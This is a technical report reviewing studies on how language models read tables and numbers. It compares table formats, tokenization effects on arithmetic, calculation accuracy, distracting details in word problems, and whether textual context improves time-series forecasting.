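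The researchers used two sets of questions. STB, which they built, has 4,356 questions about 1,089 artificial tables. HiTab has real tables with several levels of headings, and they used one question for each of 515 tables. The results table shows the share of answers that matched the reference exactly and the share that matched when the researchers compared only the numbers.

| Format | Tokens per STB table | STB, exact | STB, numbers | HiTab, exact | HiTab, numbers |
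|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 228 | 81.3% | 94.3% | 28.9% | 50.4% |
| HTML | 392 | 81.2% | 94.5% | 29.5% | 51.9% |
| MultiMarkdown | 215 | 81.0% | 94.6% | 28.1% | 52.0% |
| Markdown | 217 | 81.0% | 94.5% | 28.5% | 51.5% |
| CSV | 149 | 80.8% | 94.0% | 26.6% | 51.5% |
| LaTeX | 227 | 77.7% | 93.3% | 29.2% | 52.7% |

On STB, five of the formats scored within half a point of each other, although HTML used more than twice as many tokens as CSV. LaTeX scored 3.6 points below LTEM, but 84% of that gap came from one model, Qwen3-235B. Across the other four models, the gap was 0.7 points.

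On HiTab, LaTeX moved from last place to second, and CSV came last, 2.9 points behind HTML. CSV may have done worst because it has no way to mark a heading that covers several columns. The ranking also depends on the scoring. When the researchers compared only the numbers, LaTeX came first, CSV tied with Markdown, and LTEM came last.

The type of question mattered far more than the format. On STB, every format scored above 91% on questions that compared values and below 54% on questions that needed a total, average or similar calculation.

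STB may understate the effect of format. A model wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers kept only those on which two small models gave the same answer. This removed many faulty questions, but probably also some of the hard ones, where format might have mattered more.

HTML's extra markup may change how a model processes a table without making its answers worse. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* and found that the early layers spread their attention more widely over HTML tables than over Markdown ones. The middle layers then concentrated on the cells relevant to the question. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, HTML scored about as well as Markdown.

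### Smaller differences than they seem

Nandakishore reports that JTON, a version of JSON that writes the column names once and separates rows with semicolons, used 32% fewer tokens than compact JSON with almost the same accuracy. Ten models each answered 35 questions per format, getting 59.4% right with JTON and 59.1% with compact JSON, a difference of one answer in 350.

The largest drop in accuracy with JTON was 8.6 points (three questions), for GPT-5.1, and the largest gain was 5.7 points (two questions), for Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout. The test therefore gives no good reason to think that models are more accurate with JTON than with JSON, though it suggests that they can read JTON. The 32% saving is an average over seven datasets, and it drops to 27% without the tweets. CSV was shorter than JTON on all three collections in the token table above, but Nandakishore didn't test accuracy with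 CSV.

*TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models answer questions in several steps, filtering and sorting the table as they went. On roughly 200 questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 72.2% correctly with JSON, 71.2% with Markdown and 70.7% with LaTeX. JSON's lead over LaTeX was therefore about three questions.

JSON did better when the model had to look up values in no particular order, and worse when it had to work with several rows in order. Kwok and colleagues suggest that repeated field names make each row easier to read alone but draw attention away from values in other rows. This fits the library example, but the overall differences are so small that the results for individual question types are weak evidence.

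Larger gaps between formats can also disappear after a small change in procedure. On MMTU, a harder set, GPT-5.4 answered 46% of questions correctly with JSON and 65% with Markdown, a gap of 18.2 points before rounding. When the model also had to predict the result of each step before taking it, it scored 71% with JSON and 68% with Markdown.

Kwok and colleagues also gave the models a picture of the table. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the Wikipedia questions to 82%. GPT-5.4 gained nothing, scoring 86% with a picture and 86% to 88% with text.

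### When a model has learned one format

Format can matter much more after training. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that works alongside Qwen3-4B. It maps the connections between a table's rows, columns and values and passes a summary to the language model, which also reads the table as text. The researchers trained only the added network, then tested the system on tables in formats it had not seen in training. Finally, they trained new versions on those formats.

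| Question set | Original format | Switched to Markdown | Switched to CSV | Retrained on Markdown | Retrained on CSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructQA | 84.8% | 67.5% | 45.7% | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| HiTab | 74.5% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 72.4% | 70.9% |
| MultiHiertt | 21.6% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| MMQA | 31.1% | 29.4% | 26.3% | 31.6% | 28.5% |

Switching to CSV caused the largest drop on StructQA, which tests whether a model understands a table's structure. It lowered the score by 39 points, but a version trained on CSV scored about as well as the original. The drop therefore happened because the added network had learned to work with a different format, not because of CSV itself. On MultiHiertt, which combines several tables with text, retraining recovered only part of the loss.

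Without the added network, Qwen3-4B scored 24.3% on StructQA in the original format, 21.9% in Markdown and 20.7% in CSV. All three scores are low, and the format made little difference until training made the system dependent on one format.

Anyone using a model specially trained on tables should therefore find out which format the training used. For general models, this is also a reason to be cautious about newly invented formats. Training data contains far more HTML and Markdown than LTEM, and Kim and colleagues had to include a short guide to LTEM in their prompts. Their token counts exclude that guide.

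### Do tables beat plain text?

In 2024, Oh and colleagues reported that tables beat plain text by about 40%. If this is a relative gain, a model scoring 50% would rise to 70%, not 90%. Most of the comparisons above can't test the claim because they include only structured formats, not ordinary prose.

Eliav's experiment with a fictional encyclopedia compared prose with tables, and neither did consistently better. But its questions asked for single facts. A table may still help when a question has several conditions, such as which library branch has more than 20,000 books and fewer than 700 visits a day.

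The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much rewriting source text as a table would help a current model. If a model does the rewriting, it may also drop or change facts.

### Merged cells, nested records, units and long tables

In one example from Kim and colleagues, a merged heading, "Revenue", covers two columns named "Q1" and "Q2". Ordinary Markdown and CSV can't express merged headings. A simple solution is to name the columns "Revenue Q1" and "Revenue Q2". Similarly, if the label "Asia" covers the rows for Seoul and Tokyo, a program can repeat it in both rows.

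Marking merged cells helped very little in this test. On STB tables with merged cells but only one level of headings, models scored 79.1% with LTEM and 78.7% with Markdown. On simple tables with one row of headings, they scored 84.7% and 84.5%. Complicated tables were harder in both formats, so simplifying the table may help more than choosing a richer format.

Format made a bigger difference when the model had to write a complicated table. Kim and colleagues had three models rebuild the HiTab tables from descriptions in words, then scored how similar the text was to the correct version, from 0 to 1. HTML averaged 0.91, LaTeX 0.75, CSV 0.62 and Markdown 0.55. HTML's many tags probably raise its score, because they are much the same in every table. Still, ordinary Markdown can't represent merged cells.

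A nested record contains another record or a list, such as an order with several items. JSON can hold nested records directly. In CSV, a program can turn a fixed set of inner values into extra columns, such as `location_lat` and `location_lon`. Lists of varying length need a second table linked by an order number, and the model has to match rows across the two tables. Compact JSON is simpler if most questions concern one order at a time. JTON saves nothing on deeply nested data because it falls back to ordinary JSON, while ONTO saved 46% on records with one level of nesting.

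None of these comparisons tested different ways of giving units, so the advice here is based on how each format works. Putting the unit in the column name, as in `visits_per_day`, adds almost no text in CSV because the name appears only once. If the unit differs from row to row, it needs its own column. A note above the table is riskier, because a program that splits the table may separate the note from the rows. Numbers in CSV should have no thousands separators, since a program may read an unquoted 41,000 as two values.

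Models answer questions about long tables less accurately in every format. Kwok and colleagues grouped results by table size, combining several models and three question sets. With the three text formats, accuracy was 75% to 77% for tables of 264 to 375 tokens and 45% to 47% for tables above about 1,700 tokens. Part of this drop came from a different mix of questions, but accuracy on the Wikipedia questions alone still fell from about 84% to 72%. Within any size group, the text formats differed by at most 5 percentage points.

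Removing rows and columns that the question doesn't need is therefore a better first step than changing the format. If the table has to stay long, CSV fits the most rows. As a compromise, a program could repeat the column names every 50 rows or so, though these studies didn't test this. In a table of 500 rows and five columns, that would mean 50 names, compared with 2,500 in JSON.

### Reading errors and invented values

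A wrong figure taken from a table counts as a hallucination under the broad definition, but the accuracy scores in these studies also count errors such as refusals and correct answers in the wrong form. On STB, about 19% of answers failed the exact comparison, but only about 6% failed when the researchers compared numbers alone, so many of the errors were probably differences in wording.

Some errors in reading tables seem to begin when the model focuses on the wrong cell. Wang and colleagues examined two models on 200 lookup questions. When a model answered wrongly, its middle layers had failed to focus on the correct cell in 53% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-7B.

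An accuracy test can also miss an invented value. Kwok and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write out a table of names and counts in sorted order. The model put the names in the right order but gave everyone a count of 1, although four had counts of 2 or 3. It would have passed a test that checked only who came first.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns missing values. Kim and colleagues told models to answer "N/A" if the table lacked the answer, but they built STB from questions that the tables could answer. Their results therefore can't show whether models invent missing values more often in one format than in another. Eliav's test did leave out facts, but the omissions were too obvious to settle the question.

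### How to choose a format

1. Decide whether the model needs to do the calculation. When Deekeswar asked GPT-5.4-mini how many of 50 records were above or below some limit, it was right only 15% to 40% of the time, whatever the format. A program or database query can do the counting and give the model the result.
2. Remove unneeded rows and columns, flatten merged headings and add the units.
3. Pick a starting format and an alternative, using the table below.
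4. Test both on 100 to 200 questions from real use, keeping the data and instructions the same. Include some questions that the table can't answer, and count correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations separately.
5. If neither format is clearly better, use the one with fewer tokens.

| Data or task | Try first | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Simple table | CSV or Markdown | Compact JSON |
| Rows that a program retrieves separately | Compact JSON | Sentences |
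| Nested records | Compact JSON | Linked CSV tables |
| Merged cells or several levels of headings | CSV or Markdown with flattened headings | HTML |
| Writing a table with merged cells | HTML | LaTeX |
| Model trained on tables in one format | The training format | Retraining on the new format |

A real difference between two formats can be told from chance using only the questions that the model got right with one format and wrong with the other. If the formats are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one. If 12 questions favor CSV and 8 favor JSON, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. A split of 18 to 4 would happen less than 1% of the time, so it would be a good reason to choose CSV even if JSON were more convenient. The test needs to be repeated when the model changes, since a format that suits one model may not suit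 another, as Qwen3-235B's trouble with LaTeX shows.

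## Why do numbers cause errors that more context does not cure?

Context supplies values, but the model still has to do the calculation. If a table gives sales for March and April and the question asks for the percentage change, the model can't copy the answer from the table. A wrong result counts as a hallucination under the broad definition, and it is hard to spot because every figure the model started from is correct.

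Language models are unreliable at handling many raw values without a tool such as a calculator, even though the strongest models can now prove hard theorems. Having a program do the arithmetic removes most of these errors, but the model can still give the program the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

### How a tokenizer splits a number

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, often splits a number without regard to the value of its digits. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey, gives the example of a well-known mistake, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A tokenizer may split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The "11" means eleven hundredths and the last "9" means nine tenths, so a model that compares them as whole numbers will choose the wrong number.

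This explanation is plausible, but showing that splitting causes errors requires an experiment that changes only how the numbers are split. Singh and Strouse (2024) ran one on addition in *Tokenization counts*. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Writing the numbers with commas made it split them from the right, as people do.

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right, using commas |
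|---|---|---|
| First number, 8302080 | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number, 3529456 | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum, 11831536 | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

In the right-hand column, each group in the sum comes from the two groups above it, such as 302 + 529 = 831. In the left-hand column, the groups don't line up because the sum has one more digit than the numbers being added. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only about 8% of the time when the sum was longer than both inputs. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so the benefit came from how the digits were split rather than from a more familiar number format.

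Those models date from 2023, and tokenizers still differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that commas still match or beat plain digits for some models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in that test with single-digit tokens, did consistently worse when the numbers had any such formatting. Commas can also break a CSV file, so they are worth adding only if they improve results in a test on the model in use.

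### Copying, comparing and computing

The table below gives an invented shop's monthly sales.

```
month,sales_usd
2026-01,48210
2026-02,45975
2026-03,52340
2026-04,49188
2026-05,53902
2026-06,51467
```

Three questions about it make different demands on a model:

- **What were sales in April?** The model has to copy 49188. Attention can carry the digits over even if nothing in the model represents how large the number is.
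- **Which month had the highest sales?** The answer, May, is also in the table, but the model has to compare the sizes of six numbers to find it.
- **By what percentage did sales change from March to April?** The answer is a fall of 6.0%. That figure appears nowhere in the table, so the model has to compute it.

Arithmetic is hard for a model that answers straight away because it writes the first digit first, and that digit can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 499,999 + 500,000 is 999,999, but 499,999 + 500,001 is 1,000,000, so a change of 1 in the input changes every digit of the answer. If the model writes out the steps before the answer, it can work from the right and carry, much as people usually do on paper, but this takes more tokens.

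Adding more rows or documents to the context does not help with any of these errors, because the model has more values to choose from and still has to do the same calculation.

### What models can calculate without a tool

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from October 2025 on eight models, some at both high and low reasoning settings. The tests covered nine kinds of task, with 500 problems each. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and the lists contained only two to five numbers. The prompts banned calculators and code, but the researchers couldn't check whether the commercial models used them anyway, so those models' scores are upper limits on their performance without tools.

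The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right for four of the models.

| Model and reasoning | Largest or smallest | Sorting | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Standard deviation | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 98.8% | 98.4% | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 21 |
| GPT-5, high | 100% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 34.4% | 8,749 |
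| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 100% | 100% | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 4.4% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high | 100% | 99.8% | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 8.8% | 11,901 |
| Kimi K2, none | 99.6% | 98.4% | 70.2% | 23.2% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 78 |
| GPT OSS 120B, high | 99.2% | 99.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 12.6% | 1,820 |

Nearly all the models were close to perfect at finding the largest or smallest number and at sorting. Models that did not reason at length did far worse on the harder arithmetic. Kreitner and colleagues also used a more lenient score, the share of the 15 digits that a model gets right before its first error. Even on that score, none of these models reached 60% on multiplication, division or standard deviation.

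Long reasoning raised the scores, with GPT-5 going from 14% to 98% on multiplication, but the paper reports that it took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. That range fits most of the reasoning models on the harder tasks, though GPT OSS 120B averaged only about 1,800 to 3,100. At GPT-5's average of 16,165 tokens per division, a report with 40 percentage changes would need almost 650,000 tokens of reasoning.

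Ordinary office arithmetic should be easier than this, because a percentage change in a sales report needs only two or three correct digits, not 15. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got few divisions exactly right, but its lenient score of 29.5% works out to about four correct leading digits on average. Some answers could still be badly wrong, though, and a reader can't tell which.

Results on lists of five numbers are also a poor guide to performance on tables of five hundred. Ni tested newer models on much longer lists, apparently of 100 numbers. GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3 about 66% to 69%, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 34%. I trust the high score more than the low ones, because the scoring may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. In the same survey, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved only 26% of a set of school mathematics problems, although leading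 models usually solve more than 95% of the original set they were adapted from. Claude also did better on harder versions of those problems than on the standard ones.

Ni also found that longer reasoning does not always help. On simple numerical tasks, it raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 63% to 85% when the numbers were long, but lowered it from 93% to 86% when they were shorter. The model used about 21 times as many tokens with the longer reasoning.

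### Numbers written in different ways

Current models easily compare numbers written in the same notation, but they can fail when the notations differ. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, February 2026) tested models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered 50% to 70% of these correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whichever was larger. Models in the study compared numbers in a single notation with 100% accuracy.

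The small models' internal values contained the information needed for the comparison. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a number's size from those values. For Mistral-7B, half of the estimates were within about 2.3% of the true number. Another kind of probe identified the larger number in a pair with 94% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model.

The 2.3% figure applies only to artificial questions in a fixed form. On scientific papers, the median error was 19%. The comparison between probes and answers also slightly favors the probes, because they were trained on the task while the models were given only one example. When the researchers trained the models to answer these questions, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Training that also improved the internal comparison raised accuracy to 95%.

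Size helps too, since GPT-4.1 got 94% of pairs right without any such training. The tests didn't include reasoning models that could work at length before answering. A program can avoid these errors by converting all values to the same notation before they reach the model.

### Numbers that do not belong in the calculation

A model can read every value and calculate correctly, yet still include a number that is irrelevant to the problem. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by adding one irrelevant detail to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

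In 2024 tests, adding irrelevant details to problems cut models' accuracy by up to 65%, with Phi-3-mini affected most. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail generally did not restore its accuracy. The team did not release the problems, so later researchers have had to build their own.

The newer evidence is mixed. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to problems in Bangla. Reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models, some of which lost up to 41 points. But the best reasoning model tested was Qwen3-8B, which is small. Larger models did much better in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which put unnecessary steps into the worked reasoning that models had to continue. GPT-5.2 stayed at 99%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also lost nothing, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell by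 4 points. These results make a 65% loss on the kiwi problem seem unlikely for the leading models of 2026, but they don't settle how those models would do, because an unnecessary step in the reasoning is not the same as a misleading fact in the question.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the test to find out where the error arises in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024. They describe four stages in the model's processing:

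1. It drops surface details such as names.
2. It settles on the operations, such as adding three amounts.
3. It puts the numbers into those operations.
4. It calculates the result.

To locate the failure, the researchers took the model's internal values from a version of the problem with a harmless extra clause and inserted them while the model processed the misleading version. This restored the right answer if done before the model had settled on the operations, but had almost no effect afterwards. The misleading detail therefore causes the model to choose the wrong operations. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads that counteract the wrong plan corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of heads chosen at random.

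This matters for the choice of remedy. A calculator would add 44, 58 and 83 perfectly and still return 185.

### Three remedies tried on the sales table

The question is by what percentage sales changed from March to April. The formula is

(new − old) / old × 100

which gives (49,188 − 52,340) / 52,340 × 100, or −6.0%. A model can make several mistakes here, each of which produces a believable number. If it divides by April's sales instead of March's, it gets −6.4%. If a note beside the table mentions that $412 of April's orders shipped late, and the model subtracts them, it gets −6.8%.

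#### Computing the change beforehand

A program can add the answer to the table before the model sees it:

```
month,sales_usd,change_from_previous_month_pct
2026-03,52340,13.8
2026-04,49188,-6.0
2026-05,53902,9.6
2026-06,51467,-4.5
```

The model now has to find the right row and copy −6.0. None of the studies above tested this remedy directly, but models in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues were better at finding a number than at dividing two numbers, which is a good reason to expect it to work. The model also has no reason to subtract the late orders, since there is no calculation left to do.

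The remedy covers only the questions that the developer expected. If a user asks about the change from March to June, a model might add the three monthly changes and get −0.9%. The correct answer is −1.7%, and adding fails because each percentage has a different base. Computing the change between every pair of months is impractical, because six months contain 15 pairs but five years contain 1,770, and the extra values would become distractors. It is better to compute the few figures that people ask for most and name the periods in the label, as the column heading does here.

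#### Giving units and precision

The column name `sales_usd` shows that the values are in dollars. If March's sales were in dollars and April's in thousands of dollars, with neither labelled, the same formula would give a fall of 99.9%. Yuchi and colleagues similarly note that 5 miles is longer than 50 metres, even though 5 is less than 50. Their experiments leave units out, so they don't show how much labels help.

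Rounding the sales to whole thousands before giving them to the model turns March into 52 and April into 49, so the calculated change is −5.8% instead of −6.0%. The prompt should therefore contain the unrounded values. It should also specify the precision of the answer, such as one decimal place, because a model that answers without a tool is more likely to get the later digits wrong, and they are unnecessary in a sales report.

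Stating units and precision removes ambiguity, but it doesn't by itself make the model less likely to divide incorrectly.

#### Running code or querying a database

If the model can run code, it can write a short program and report the output:

```
import csv

with open("sales.csv") as f:
    sales = {r["month"]: int(r["sales_usd"]) for r in csv.DictReader(f)}

old, new = sales["2026-03"], sales["2026-04"]
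print(old, new, round((new - old) / old * 100, 1))
```

This prints 52340, 49188 and −6.0. The program reads the values from the file, so the model doesn't have to retype them and can't miscopy one. The same code handles March to June with one small change, so it is more flexible than a column computed beforehand. A database query can also handle a table with millions of rows, because only the result has to fit in the context.

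The arithmetic is now reliable, but the code can still give a wrong answer without any error message. It will print −6.4 if it divides by `new`, and −6.8 if it first subtracts the late orders. In a database such as PostgreSQL, dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so (49188 − 52340) / 52340 gives 0, and the model might report that sales did not change.

Experiments on older models also suggest that having models write code does not fully solve the problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined another finding of Mirzadeh and colleagues, that models do worse when the names and numbers in a familiar problem change. Only 8 of 20 open models showed a clear change in accuracy, and some of the remaining effect was explained by the larger numbers in the new problems. When those eight models wrote Python functions,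 seven no longer showed a clear drop. But for five of those seven, the drop also disappeared when the prompt used differently worded solutions in plain English, so code can explain the improvement in at most two models. The paper also cites work in which larger numbers made models reason worse even though an outside program did the calculating.

For the sales question, the most dependable set-up is to let the model run code on unrounded, labelled data and to compute the most common figures beforehand. The prompt should also require the inputs along with the result, as in "Sales fell 6.0%, from $52,340 in March to $49,188 in April." A second program can then look up both months and repeat the division. That check would catch the wrong base, the late orders and the database's false zero, provided the model picked the months the user meant.

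## Does describing numerical data in words help a model predict from it?

Text helps a model predict when it adds information missing from the numbers, such as news that a cash machine will be closed next week, but it helps much less when it only describes the data. In a 2026 test, replacing the numbers with a written summary made predictions worse unless researchers had trained the model for the task. When forecasting data came with ordinary news and reports, a recent method that used the text had an average error about 2% lower than the best numbers-only model.

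A program could answer the sales questions in the previous section exactly, but no formula gives next month's sales or how rested someone will feel tomorrow. For these tasks, the model has to estimate, and background text might improve the estimate.

### A readiness score from a fitness watch

In *Health-LLM*, Kim, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models on ten prediction tasks using data from wearable devices, including stress, sleep quality and calories burned. One task was to predict a person's readiness for exercise on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared five versions of the prompt, shown here in shortened form for one user.

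| Version | Background text | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 14-day averages: 812 steps, 97 calories burned, heart rate 66.54 at rest, 487 minutes of sleep. Mood: 3 out of 5 |
| User profile | Male, aged 23, height 182 cm | The same averages |
| Health definition | Readiness means how prepared the body is for exercise, and depends on activity, recent sleep and heart rate variability | The same averages |
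| Daily readings | None | A list for each measure, such as heart rates of 69.32, 67.72 and so on to 64.55, with some days missing |
| Everything | Profile and definition | The daily lists |

The paper's abstract reports that added context improved performance by "up to 23.8%", which is a best case, not an average. The paper's best cases are larger when it groups results by model (44.58%, for Palmyra-Med) or by dataset (34.46%, for one of the four).

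On average, the health definition helped most. It is also the only addition that explains what the model is supposed to predict, though it mentions heart rate variability, for which none of the five prompts provides data. Daily readings gave Palmyra-Med its 44.58% gain but did not help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Kim and colleagues suggest that these larger models could already capture the statistical features of the data. The comparison of prompts covered only eight of the 12 models and left out Gemini-Pro and Llama 2.

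A model can improve greatly in relative terms and still predict worse than a very simple rule. The paper lists how many times each sleep-quality rating occurred, and 743 of the 1,418 ratings were a 3. Always answering 3 would miss by about 0.50 points on average. GPT-4 missed by 0.73 without worked examples and by 0.48 with three examples and a vote among five attempts at reasoning, which is about the same as always answering 3. The test used a tenth of the data, where the mix of ratings may differ a little. The paper doesn't report a constant guess as a baseline for any of its numerical scores.

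The choice of error measure can also reverse a result. On readiness, adding reasoning and voting to the three examples cut GPT-4's average error from 1.64 points to 0.86, but raised its error as a percentage of the true score from 24.0% to 36.7%.

### Forecasts with captions

A stricter test did include a constant guess. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write thousands of imaginary scenarios, each with a caption and a program that generated a matching time series. They then gave GPT-4 the first 80% of each of 2,000 series and asked it to forecast the rest, with and without the captions and other descriptions.

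Some of the captions gave information about the period to be forecast. One described electricity use as rising in the daytime and falling at night. Even with this caption, GPT-4's forecast from 19:15 onwards missed the sharp drop near midnight.

The text improved 1,040 of the 2,000 forecasts and made the others worse. If it had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Even with the text, GPT-4 did no better overall than a rule that repeated the median of the past values. That rule should have been easy to beat, because the researchers had designed the series to contain interruptions.

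The captions may have helped so little because GPT-4 often failed to match descriptions to data. In another part of the study, it saw only the values and had to pick the matching caption from four. It was right 33.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% for people and 25% for guessing.

### Tasks that need the text

In most collections that pair text with data, nobody has checked whether the text helps. To fix this, *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks, mostly based on real data from fields such as energy, transport and retail. The researchers wrote the text for each task by hand so that a good forecast would depend on it. Human reviewers judged the text relevant in 95% of the cases they checked.

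In one task, a model is given past withdrawals from a cash machine and told that the machine will be unavailable during a certain period. The past values don't indicate the closure, so a forecaster given only the numbers will predict normal withdrawals. The researchers changed the real data to zero for the closure, so the text is always true.

#### How the benchmark scores a forecast

Each model produces 25 forecasts for every case, because a useful forecast should show how uncertain it is. The scoring starts from a standard measure called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At each point in time, the CRPS is the average distance between the forecasts and the true value, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. It is zero only if every forecast is exactly right. The benchmark combines these scores as follows:

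score = α × (½ × average CRPS inside the key period + ½ × average CRPS outside it + 10 × penalty)

The key period is the part of the forecast that the text affects most, which here is the closure. If the machine is closed for 3 days out of 30, those days get half the combined weight of the two averages instead of a tenth. The penalty applies when forecasts break a stated limit, such as a maximum value. The factor α puts tasks with large and small numbers on the same scale. Lower scores are better.

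#### Which kinds of text helped

The benchmark uses five kinds of text, and a task can contain several. The table compares Chronos-Large, a forecasting model that reads only numbers, with two language models that also read the text.

| What the text provides | Example | Chronos-Large, numbers only | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent facts | The series shows solar power, so it is zero at night | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.174 |
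| Facts about the past | Average values from before the data begin | 0.179 | 0.118 | 0.146 |
| Facts about the future | The cash machine will be closed | 0.379 | 0.121 | 0.075 |
| A related quantity | The number of field fires, when forecasting other incidents | 0.255 | 0.250 | 0.164 |
| Cause and effect | Whether field fires influence those incidents | 0.460 | 0.858 | 0.398 |
| All tasks | | 0.326 | 0.274 | 0.159 |

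Text about the future helped most. Llama's score was 80% lower than Chronos-Large's on tasks with this kind of text, but only 13% lower on tasks with causal information. A planned closure determines the values directly, whereas a model given a causal statement still has to work out how large the effect will be.

Williams and colleagues report that the text improved Llama's score by 67.1%, which implies a score of about 0.48 without text, much worse than Chronos-Large's 0.326. For someone who already has a good numerical forecaster, the more relevant comparison is between Chronos-Large and Llama with text, which scored 0.159, a 51% improvement.

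#### Serious failures

Some forecasts were off by at least five times the range of the true values. The researchers called these significant failures and capped their scores at 5, which is more than 30 times Llama's average score.

A few such failures can outweigh many good forecasts. GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank across tasks than Llama, 4.38 against 4.52, but a much worse average score. One of its failures was on a task whose text used scientific notation, which also caused errors in the comparison tests in the previous section. The smallest Qwen model failed so badly on some tasks that its average was worse with the text than without it. A business that orders stock automatically might therefore prefer a model whose typical forecast is worse but that fails badly less often.

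### Why requiring the text produces larger gains

Suppose a shop attaches a news summary to every weekly forecast. Using the news cuts the model's error by 60% in one week out of ten and changes nothing in the other nine. If all the weeks are equally hard to forecast, the average improvement is 6%. The same model would show a 60% improvement on a benchmark made only of weeks in which the news helps.

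Unimportant text can also make a forecast worse, since a model may react to an alarming story that has no effect on sales. A benchmark that excludes such text tests whether a model can use important information, but it can't measure this harm. The shop also needs to know how often its own text is important.

This difference can't fully explain the poor result with captions in 2024, because many of those captions were highly relevant. The studies also used different models and different ways of asking for a forecast, and both differences probably contributed.

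### Passing a language model's forecast to a specialist

Language models can infer that a closure means no withdrawals, but they are often imprecise with long lists of numbers. Forecasting models trained on time series have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called Context as Covariates (CoCo). A covariate is a second series that a forecaster uses to help predict the first, such as temperature when predicting electricity use.

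1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads the past values and the text and forecasts the next 16 values. It does this several times.
2. A program takes the median forecast for each future date. These medians become the first covariate.
3. The program also measures how much the repeated forecasts disagree on each date, relative to the normal variation in the series. This becomes the second covariate, and a low value means that the language model was consistent.
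4. Chronos2, the specialist forecaster, receives the past values and both covariates and produces the final forecast.

The first covariate also needs values for past dates. The program sets each of these to the true next value plus a little noise, so the covariate closely predicts the next value throughout the past data, and Chronos2 learns to rely on it. The second covariate is meant to reduce that reliance when the language model is uncertain.

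In the first of two training stages, the language model learns from a reward of 1/(1 + *e*₁/*e*₀), where *e*₁ is Chronos2's error with the language model's forecast and *e*₀ is its error without it. A forecast that leaves the error unchanged gets 0.5, and the reward approaches 1 as *e*₁ approaches zero. In the second stage, Chronos2 trains on the covariates that the language model produces.

They tested CoCo on 30 datasets, including prices, weather and traffic, with different lengths of history, for 95 settings in all.

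| Method | Reads text | Average error | Settings in which CoCo was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo | Yes | 0.719 | – |
| Chronos2 with encoded text, trained on the same data | Yes | 0.734 | 68 of 95 |
| TiRex1 | No | 0.735 | 60 of 95 |
| Chronos2, trained on the same data | No | 0.738 | 64 of 95 |
| Chronos2 | No | 0.745 | 81 of 95 |
| Chronos2 with encoded text | Yes | 0.763 | 74 of 95 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.836 | 85 of 95 |

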